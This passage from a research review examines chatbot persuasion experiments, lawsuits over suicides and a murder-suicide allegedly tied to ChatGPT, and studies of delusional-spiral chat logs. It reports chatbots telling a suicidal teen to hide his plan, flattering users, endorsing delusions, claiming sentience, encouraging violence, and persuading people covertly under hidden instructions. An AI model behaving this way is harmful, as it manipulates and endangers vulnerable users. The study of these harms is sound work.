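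Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with either one of these people or an AI model, and were not told which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each shift against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | None | 4.7 |
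| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Choice of issues, about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | Prompt to supply information | about 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human persuader reliably did better than the AI average. Of the participants who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

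The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Participants who talked with this restricted version rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a hundred-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much. This is some evidence that information persuades people more than warmth does in a first conversation with a stranger. The researchers note that messages from a friend or a doctor may work differently.

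Participants' sense that a persuader had lied also barely correlated with the share of the persuader's claims that were false (r = 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of opinion.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. Even so, it is unusual for a quarter-hour conversation to have a detectable effect nearly a year later.

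### Donations and petitions

The last of the experiments with expert persuaders measured persuasion by how much money participants gave up, rather than by the number they chose on a scale. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser about the charity Save the Children and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

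The AI outperformed the canvassers partly because it persuaded more people to give, and donors who had talked with it also gave about 13 pence more each. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice. By then the researchers could not detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

In an earlier pair of experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. They instructed the models not to reveal this aim. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organization behind the petition. The conversations lasted about seven minutes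 and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

In the second experiment, the same conversations raised support for the petitions by only 0.15 SD but led nearly one extra person in five to sign. Measuring opinions alone would have shown a small effect and missed the increase in signing.

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. They found no significant correlation, either across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment (r = 0.05) or across eight persuasion strategies in the second (r = 0.18). This is limited evidence that the two effects are unrelated, because with only eight strategies, the true correlation in the second experiment could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

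The information prompt was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, raising the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments added 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies did best, adding 23.7 points. All eight worked, and the differences between them were small compared with the effect of having the conversation at all.

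The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but increased signing mainly among people who had. The chatbot led these earlier supporters to act on a view they already held. Experiments that try to persuade people against their existing views miss this kind of influence, which is closer to what relatives allege in many crisis cases.

### Whether these effects are modest

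The effects are large compared with those of other political persuasion. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. According to Science in Poland, the effects that Lin and colleagues found among American voters were about four times those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Rand told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points is "not a huge effect" but is substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

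These comparisons are per person reached, and advertisements reach people who did not ask for them. If a chatbot conversation moves votes by four points but only one voter in twenty has one, the average effect on the electorate is 0.2 points. An advertisement that moves votes by half a point and reaches everyone has a larger effect. The researchers who ran the British experiments doubt that many people would sit through a long, fact-filled political discussion with a chatbot unless paid. When Velez and colleagues inserted arguments into eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use, opinions hardly changed.

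The effects also shrink over time. The average shift is 13 points on the day of the conversation, which is hard to call modest, but a modest 2 points remain ten months later.

Even the largest of these effects is small compared with what happens in a crisis case, where a person holds on to a belief that all their family and friends reject, or does something dangerous and irreversible. Participants in the petition and donation experiments could give away at most a £4 bonus. Signing a petition takes a minute, and many people will do it for a cause they like if asked. A chatbot's success at getting signatures is therefore weak evidence that it could persuade someone to act against their own interests in a way that almost nobody would on request.

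These researchers measured opinions on policies and candidates, voting intentions, petition signatures, small donations, and effort on a clicking task that raised money for charity. They did not measure actual votes, large or regular donations, or decisions about health. They also did not measure whether participants became delusional, withdrew from their families, or thought about harming themselves or others. The 2025 experiments had 76,977 participants, enough that a reaction affecting one person in ten thousand could have occurred seven or eight times, but three questions about a government policy would not have revealed it.

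## Crisis cases in court filings and news reports

Most of what the public knows about crisis cases comes from lawsuits filed by people who blame the chatbot. Independent sources rarely confirm more than who died and when. Sewell Setzer III, Adam Raine, Allan Brooks, Stein-Erik Soelberg and Mathias Habib came to harm in different ways, but as of December 2026, no court has decided whether a chatbot caused the harm in any of their cases.

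### Sewell Setzer III

Setzer, a 14-year-old, used Character.AI, a service where users talk with companion chatbots mostly created by other users. After he died by suicide, his mother, Megan Garcia of Florida, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that his death resulted from extensive and deeply intimate conversations with the chatbots. Character.AI offered companionship from the start, so an emotional bond is central to Garcia's claim. The other four cases involve ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant.

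Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the parties settled. The settlement ended the lawsuit without a finding on the facts, so it neither confirms nor refutes Garcia's account. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is seeking a buyer under court supervision.

### Adam Raine

The *First Amended Complaint* that Raine's parents filed in San Francisco through their law firm, Edelson PC, gives an unusually detailed public account of his conversations with ChatGPT. According to the complaint, he began using it regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar, and by November he was also using it to explore his hobbies. Late that fall he wrote that he felt lonely, anxious and empty, and that his grandmother and his dog had recently died. He asked whether he had a mental illness. He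 also brought up suicide himself, writing that the thought of it calmed him when his anxiety was bad.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him that many anxious people found such thoughts reassuring. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the side he chose to show, while it had seen everything and was "Still your friend." The complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him from January 2025 and helped him plan his death in April. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to.

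If the quotations are accurate, some of these replies were manipulative as well as validating. The reply about his brother appealed to his loneliness without giving him any reason to trust his family less, and it came from a system that could not be a friend in the sense he needed.

According to the complaint, his use also grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. If each chat was one exchange, one day in April had as many exchanges as about 43 of the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

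His parents connect this growth to a change in OpenAI's rules. They allege that on February 12, 2025, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations." However, he might have written more because his condition was worsening for other reasons. If the new rule drove the increase, other users who wrote about self-harm should also have started writing more around then. OpenAI's records could show whether they did.

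OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. His parents claim that the company could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and that it already used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

### Allan Brooks

Brooks developed a delusion about mathematics while using ChatGPT and later recovered. He sued in Los Angeles on November 6, 2025, at age 48, seeking damages for psychological injury. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped his suit with 11 others in February so that one judge could handle them all.

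The lawyers who asked to group eight people's cases wrote that Brooks suffered from "AI-related delusional disorder," which is not an established psychiatric diagnosis. Their memorandum applies the same phrase to all eight, including Adam Raine, although his parents' complaint describes despair and suicidal thoughts rather than delusions. The shared label makes the cases look more alike than they are.

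Brooks survived, so he can testify about what he believed and why he stopped believing it, and a doctor can examine him. His recovery has more than one possible explanation. A delusion might fade because the person stops having the conversations that sustained it, but people also recover from brief psychotic episodes unrelated to chatbots.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg

In August 2025, Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. Fortune (2025) attributed these facts to the police. The claims about ChatGPT's role come from two lawsuits, one over each death.

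Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in a California state court in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court about three weeks later. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the son's estate alleges ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, while the mother's estate alleges it convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose."

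Validating a suspicion and convincing someone of a divine mission are different kinds of influence. Both may have happened, with Soelberg supplying the suspicion and the chatbot giving him a heroic role in it. But neither suit portrays him as a healthy man whom the chatbot made delusional. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* summarizes the federal claim as alleging that OpenAI designed its AI to delude a "mentally unwell son."

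If the allegations are true, the conversations contributed to the death of someone who took no part in them, a kind of harm that researchers would miss if they measured only an experiment's participants.

### Mathias Habib

Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. In a lawsuit filed that October, his father says the conversations changed after Habib mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. He alleges that ChatGPT then acted as a philosophy mentor and brought up existential ideas Habib had not asked about (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

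In late March he wrote about suicidal thoughts and asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers. The suit also alleges that in April ChatGPT agreed to help him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

This case differs from Raine's because the family claims that the chatbot introduced the theme that led toward suicide. The public evidence for that claim is thin so far. The father, Charbel Habib, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. Any long conversation about ancient ethics would probably contain these words, and the count does not show who used them first,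 as the dated messages would.

His father describes him as religious and down-to-earth, and says the family never worried about his use of ChatGPT. This is some evidence against earlier mental illness, but teenagers often hide distress from their parents, and these parents had no particular reason to look for it.

### What the courts have decided

The rulings so far concern procedure. OpenAI supported grouping the California cases, while Raine's parents and the bank acting for Adams's estate opposed it. By December 1, 2026, the group assigned to Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 suits, including the Habib family's. In the federal suit over Soelberg's death, OpenAI argued that the case was too similar to the one in state court. In April 2026, a judge rejected that argument and let both cases proceed, without ruling on how ChatGPT had affected Soelberg.

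One of the main disputes in the California cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so this rule would not apply. The families answer that choices such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety are product defects. They are also suing for negligence, which would require them to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

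OpenAI has used another defense in a Florida case about a mass shooting at a university in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A court could accept either defense even if a chatbot contributed to the harm, so a victory for OpenAI would not necessarily mean that the conversations were harmless.

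A verdict for a family would be stronger evidence of causation, though perhaps not as strong as people expect. California juries generally need only find that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm. A jury could therefore blame a chatbot for a death that also had other causes.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14, mainly accusing the company of making unfounded claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. The eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations.

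### How cases come to public notice

A crisis becomes a public case only if someone finds the conversations, concludes that they mattered and tells an outsider, so a case can stay hidden if the messages are deleted or the family gives up. Charbel Habib suspected something was wrong when he saw a video his son had left. Lebanese security forces began examining the boy's devices, but the family heard nothing for three months. Habib eventually reached lawyers in the United States. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents him, announced the suit in a press release two days after filing it, and by December the local press in San Francisco was covering his story.

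Lawyers then decide which cases to take. Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center brought the first wrongful-death suit against Character.AI and many of those against OpenAI. In the memorandum that led to the San Francisco Superior Court order, they wrote that they were investigating dozens of other potential claimants. Lawyers have good reasons to prefer cases in which the person suffered severe harm and left a clear written record, and the company can pay.

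The lawyers' choices also affect how similar the cases look. To get the suits grouped, the lawyers had to show that the cases raised common questions, and they stressed that all eight concerned the same model, GPT-4o. Lawyers assembling a set of suits to put before one judge would tend to choose similar ones, whether or not GPT-4o was unusually dangerous.

Some of the similarity comes from how the filings were drafted. The Raine complaint blames the death on persistent memory, human-like empathy, sycophancy, efforts to prolong conversations and constant availability. The memorandum for the grouped cases repeats that list almost word for word, and Tech Justice Law had helped prepare the first Raine complaint. The list covers personalization, relationship-seeking behavior, validation and amount of exposure. It omits self-selection, the one candidate explanation that could help OpenAI.

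Journalists can report a new lawsuit quickly because the complaint supplies a named family and quotable messages. Coverage may then lead other families to search a dead relative's phone. Harrison Dupré writes that Garcia's suit set off a wave of lawsuits. The increase from 12 grouped suits in February 2026 to 33 in December could reflect more harm, more families who knew what to look for, or both. Cases also become known through support groups, especially those of people who recovered from a delusion and do not want to sue.

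Court filings and news reports miss people who lived alone, families who want privacy, and many cases in countries far from the companies' home courts. They also miss conversations in which a chatbot persuaded someone to get help, because those don't lead to lawsuits.

### Whether the chatbots caused the harm

A chatbot can contribute to a suicide without suggesting it. The best evidence comes from moments when the user was undecided. Adam Raine wrote that he lived for his family and, according to the complaint, that he wanted someone to find out and stop him. If the chatbot had urged him to show his parents the message, he could have received help that day, but according to the complaint it asked him to keep his plan hidden. Most people would hold a friend who sent that reply partly responsible for what followed. The debunking and petition experiments make this influence more plausible,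 because their conversations changed beliefs and actions within minutes and Raine's went on for months.

The best alternative explanation is self-selection, meaning that these people were already becoming ill or suicidal and the growing number of messages was a symptom. Raine wrote about anxiety and emptiness within about three months of starting to use ChatGPT regularly. Soelberg's estate, which is suing over how he was treated, regards him as having been unwell. Another plaintiff, in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, has bipolar disorder and says ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it.

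Coincidence would also produce many deaths among users. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Suppose they died by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 people a year, which is roughly the worldwide rate, and that chatbots had no effect on them:

700,000,000 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 70,000 deaths a year

The real figure would differ because ChatGPT's users are not representative of the world's population. Still, some of these people would have discussed their plans with ChatGPT, and their families could have found the messages. A few dozen lawsuits are far too few to show whether deaths have risen, and even a thousand additional suicides a year would be hard to notice among 70,000.

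This calculation explains why some users die, but not why ChatGPT would ask a boy to hide his plan from his family. To conclude that the chatbot was not responsible for his death, one would have to believe he would have died even after a better reply. That is possible, but suicidal crises are often brief, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

The claim that a chatbot contributed is strongest for Raine on the evidence now public, because the replies his parents quote respond directly to his wish for rescue. Soelberg's illness may well have come first, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT helped focus it on his mother. The Habib family's claim depends heavily on the order of messages, which a court has yet to examine. Researchers who analyze complete chat logs can check the order of messages for many users at once.

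### Experiments and crisis cases compared

The conversations in these cases differ from those in a typical experiment in nearly every way that could affect the result. The right-hand column includes allegations that no court has tested.

| | Typical single-conversation experiment | The five crisis cases |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About 8 to 15 minutes | About seven months of regular use for Raine, with more than 300 chats a day by the end; more than two years for Habib, mostly on ordinary subjects |
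| Who chose the topic | The researchers, or the participant within limits the researchers set | Usually the user; Habib's family says ChatGPT introduced existential themes |
| Direction of influence | Toward a position assigned to the chatbot, often against the participant's view | Mostly validation of the user's own belief or plan; new ideas from the chatbot alleged for Soelberg and Habib |
| Memory | None from earlier conversations; sometimes a short profile | Persistent memory of personal details, alleged in the Raine and Brooks suits |
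| Emotional bond | Little or none with an unfamiliar chatbot | Intimate companion for Setzer, confidant for Raine, philosophy mentor for Habib |
| Outcome measured | Ratings on a scale; sometimes a signature or small donation | Suicide for Setzer, Raine and Habib; a killing and suicide for Soelberg; a delusion followed by recovery for Brooks |
| How the person came to be counted | Joined a paid study and counted whatever the result | Came to harm, after which the person, a relative or an estate went to a lawyer |

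## Chat logs from users who reported delusions

Complete chat logs include the messages that lawyers leave out of their complaints, so researchers can count how often a chatbot flattered its user or endorsed a delusion. Stanford University researchers led three studies of logs from people who went through a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot develop and reinforce beliefs detached from reality. All three studies draw on the same small group of users, so their findings are not independent.

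### The users and their logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many belonged to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. Others had appeared in news stories. Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs suing OpenAI, helped the researchers find participants.

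The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, the model involved in the first grouped lawsuits.

Three participants supplied 57% of the messages in the collection, and five supplied a single conversation each. The heaviest user's log has 121,415 messages over 583 days, or roughly 100 exchanges a day.

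### How a language model labeled the messages

The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, the relationship between user and chatbot, the user's mental health, and harm to self or others. A language model scored how well each message matched each code, using the three messages before it as context.

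To check these labels, three human raters judged each of 560 messages, 20 for each code. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.61 among the humans and 0.57 between the language model and the human majority. The model matched the majority on 78% of messages.

Most of the model's errors were false alarms. It flagged 116 messages that the human majority rejected, and missed only 8 of the 191 that the majority said matched a code. Accuracy varied by code. The majority accepted 13 of the 14 messages flagged as a chatbot claiming sentience and 11 of the 12 flagged as a chatbot expressing romantic interest, but only 4 of the 13 flagged as ascribing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Twenty messages per code is a small test, but it suggests that the counts of sentience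 claims and romantic messages are more trustworthy than some of the others.

### Sycophancy and delusional content

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages matched at least one sycophancy code. The March 2026 preprint also gave a figure above 80%, but the authors' summary of the published version uses 70%. Much of the sycophancy was simple encouragement. About 65% of chatbot messages praised or reassured the user, and a remark such as "You're on the right track" was enough to count.

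Other sycophancy was more extreme. The language model labeled 37.5% of chatbot messages as ascribing grand significance to users or their ideas, but this label had a high rate of false alarms, so the true share could be much lower. One chatbot compared a user to Einstein after the user claimed to have invented faster-than-light travel.

Users expressed delusional beliefs in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots endorsed such beliefs in about 29% of theirs and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. These figures are averages across participants, so a log with 125 messages counts as much as one with 121,415. The researchers also report that more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion, but that figure includes messages about themes such as souls and awakening, which many people discuss without being delusional.

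### Emotional bonds and the length of conversations

All 19 participants expressed friendship or romantic interest toward the chatbot. The preprint gives two counts for romantic interest alone, 19 in one place and 15 in another, and the published summary uses 15. The preprint's results table shows that 15 participants sent at least five romantic messages, so the count of 19 probably includes people who sent only one or two, and the language model may have mislabeled some of those messages.

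Chatbots often returned users' romantic interest. After a user expressed such interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high. Some of this increase would appear even if the chatbot never responded to the user's feelings, because romantic messages from both sides cluster in the same conversations.

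Moore and colleagues also tested whether certain messages predicted longer conversations. For each code, they fitted this equation to the messages:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message matches the code, 0 if not) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long as after a message at the same relative position that was not coded as romantic (e^b > 2). Chatbot claims of sentience also predicted longer conversations.

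Declarations of love may keep people talking, which would support the idea that relationship-seeking behavior increases exposure dose. But long conversations also give affection more time to develop, and a lonely evening could lead to both affection and a longer conversation. The equation controls for how far through the conversation a message came, but this does not rule out either alternative.

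The equation also does not separate patterns within one person's conversations from differences between people. Romantic messages made up about 22% of all chatbot messages but only 9% of those in the average participant's log, so they were concentrated among the heaviest users. If a few participants both enjoyed romantic role-play and talked at great length, romance would predict length even if it never prolonged a conversation. An experiment could settle the question by randomly varying how affectionate a chatbot is.

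### Responses to suicidal and violent statements

Two researchers read every user message that the language model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm and 82 about harming others.

| Chatbot response | After suicidal or self-harm statements | After violent statements |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings behind them | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
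| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The preprint states in one sentence that chatbots encouraged violence in 17% of cases, but its figure shows 33.3%. The 17% is almost certainly the rate at which they discouraged violence, copied into the wrong sentence. The published summary gives 16.7% for discouraging violence and 33.3% for encouraging it.

Even the corrected figure is uncertain. The researchers checked all the users' violent statements by hand but relied on the language model to classify the chatbots' replies. In testing, a majority of human raters accepted only 3 of the 10 replies that the model had flagged as facilitating violence and 3 of the 10 it had flagged as discouraging it. Only two participants sent five or more violent messages, so the percentages may also reflect a few unusual conversations.

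One user threatened to kill employees of an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her first, and told him that if he still wanted to "burn them" afterwards, he should do it with her beside him.

### Why the lack of a comparison group matters

Moore and colleagues had no logs from similar users who came to no harm, so their study cannot show whether chatbots were more sycophantic toward these 19 people than toward anyone else. If GPT-4o praised 65% of all users' messages, praise alone would not explain why these users became delusional and others did not, though it could still harm a vulnerable minority.

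A useful comparison group would be people who talked with the same model for as long and about similar subjects, such as consciousness or new theories in physics, without becoming delusional. The researchers acknowledge that their codes describe what happened in these logs and cannot be used to distinguish delusional conversations from others.

### The order of events

Logs are better suited to showing who introduced a belief and how the other side responded. According to the researchers' summaries, one participant came to believe there was a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained physics incorrectly. Another doubted the chatbot's claims of sentience and cited articles and friends' accounts as evidence against them. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered a suppressed truth. In both conversations, the chatbot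 did more than validate what the user already believed.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for such influence across all 19 logs. Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages before it:

log-odds of a delusional message = speaker's baseline + influence of the other side's earlier delusional messages + influence of the speaker's own earlier delusional messages

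Each message's influence fades from turn to turn, but a new delusional message can add to what remains of the previous ones. The researchers fitted the model with and without the chatbot's influence on the user, and the full model fitted far better. The test statistic was 2,988, compared with about 3 expected from a useless addition of the same size.

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved within half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but faded more slowly, so it was the larger effect after about two turns. The chatbot's earlier messages affected its own later ones for even longer, and on average they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. A chatbot that has agreed with a delusion therefore tends to keep agreeing, which may help sustain the delusion after the user expresses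 it less often.

This is evidence against the idea that chatbots merely echo their users, but it is weaker than evidence from a randomized experiment. A user who is becoming ill might hint at a belief before stating it outright. If the chatbot spells out the belief first, the user's later statement will look like a response to the chatbot, even if the user would have made it anyway. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that such unmeasured causes could affect their results. They consider it unethical to run an experiment that manipulates a chatbot's behavior toward such users.

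### Replaying the conversations to newer models

Researchers can, however, vary the chatbot without exposing anyone to the new one. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how other models would have replied in 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from the logs of 18 users. The tested model received the conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. For the user's following message, the researchers returned to the original transcript, with the original chatbot's replies, so the tested model's replies never affected the rest of the conversation.

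GPT-5.1 then judged the replies against 16 of the chatbot codes. The table shows the percentage of replies that matched five of them.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Facilitated violence | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 14.6 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 3.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 9.3 | 30.0 |
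| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 0.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 6.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 13.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 4.6 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 14.9 | 37.4 |

The original chatbots' replies are a misleading baseline because the researchers chose excerpts where the chatbot had shown the behavior being tested, so almost any new set of replies would show it less often. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but when the researchers ran it again, it endorsed delusions in only 36.7% of its new ones. The rerun also lacked the instructions and memory that the chatbot may have had in ordinary use, so the test may underestimate how often these behaviors occur in real conversations.

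The rerun of GPT-4o is the fairer comparison for GPT-5.4, which did much better on every measure in the table. Across all four delusion codes, GPT-5.4's rate was 35 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 28 to 42), and it remained lower when the researchers left out any one participant. This fits the conspiracy experiments, in which GPT-5.2 usually declined to argue for the theory.

Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo on most measures, and Grok 4.20, released in 2026, endorsed delusions more often than GPT-4o. Google's larger model improved between versions 2.5 and 3.1, but the share of replies in which its small Flash-Lite model endorsed delusions rose from 48% to 62%. Larger models did not reliably do better either. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed delusions but almost never discouraged self-harm, so a low rate of harmful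 replies does not mean a model will help someone in danger.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 more of the earlier conversation. With 350 additional messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Only long conversations have that many earlier messages, so the two figures don't come from exactly the same set of excerpts. In a separate analysis that accounted for how often the original chatbot had already shown the behavior, each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points.

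A long conversation can therefore affect the chatbot's replies as well as the user. A model may behave much better in a three-exchange experiment than after several hundred messages about the same delusion. This makes the amount of exposure a more plausible explanation for the crisis cases, but the replays did not test how users would have responded to the new replies. A better reply might have ended the delusional spiral, or the user might have ignored it or switched to another chatbot.

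The newest models in the test date from spring 2026, and developers have since released others. Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026) allows researchers to apply for access to 725 excerpts, which they could use to test later models.

### What the logs leave out

Eight of the 19 logs have no message dates, so nobody can match them to events in the user's life. Even a dated log does not show whether the person was sleeping, taking medication or still seeing friends. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) provides some of this context through interviews with nine people who said they had been through a spiral. They often began by using the chatbot for practical tasks and moved on to emotional support or grand joint projects. Some lost sleep or money, and some contacted outsiders or pursued patents for what they believed they had discovered.

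In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 written reports collected by the Human Line Project, about half from users and half from people who knew them. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. Across all 185, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% a relationship breakdown and 17% a lost job. Among people who reported their own case, 55% already had a psychiatric diagnosis, which matters for self-selection and may never appear in a chat log.

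These reports, by contrast, can undercount validation by the chatbot. Only 49% of those describing delusions clearly recorded that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs, whereas the chatbot endorsed delusions at least five times in each of the 19 logs. The people filling in the form may have failed to recognize the validation or left it out. Morrin and colleagues warn that an outcome missing from a report may still have happened.

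Both collections rely on people who concluded that a chatbot had harmed them or someone they knew. They miss people who still believe their delusions, who have no reason to join a support group for chatbot harm, and users who weren't harmed. AI companies hold the conversations of all these people, and Moore and colleagues want them to share anonymized records with independent researchers, including records of worrying patterns of use that never led to a reported harm.

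## Experiments that last days, weeks or months

In longer experiments, researchers can randomize how often a chatbot makes an argument, how warmly it behaves and whether it remembers the user. This lets them measure how much long exposure, an emotional bond or the chatbot's memory matters, which they cannot do with single conversations.

### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform that worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. Participants could also import their preferences from a chatbot they already used. Over the four weeks they spent getting used to the platform, their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

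The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group of 1,422 people used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of basic income. The other two groups used the ordinary version, and one of them (632 people) had the openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The chatbot's secret instructions were to bring up basic income only when a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty. It was to add one or two sentences for its side, at most once per conversation, and to say nothing about basic income if no natural opening came.

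After eight weeks, the covert arguments had shifted opinions by 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), or about 0.05 points on the five-point scale. They shifted the hypothetical vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The single open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 SD and the vote by 21 percentage points. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was building up.

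The same two models did persuade people in a separate experiment, shifting opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single conversation.

Secrecy was not the main obstacle either, since a covert argument can change opinions, at least for a while, if people are discussing its subject with the chatbot. During the first four weeks, the researchers had secretly told the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health and paid participants to discuss social media with it. Afterwards, these participants were 0.17 SD more favorable to social media than people whose chatbot had given a balanced account. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later and indistinguishable from zero after nine weeks.

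### Receiving a message and accepting it

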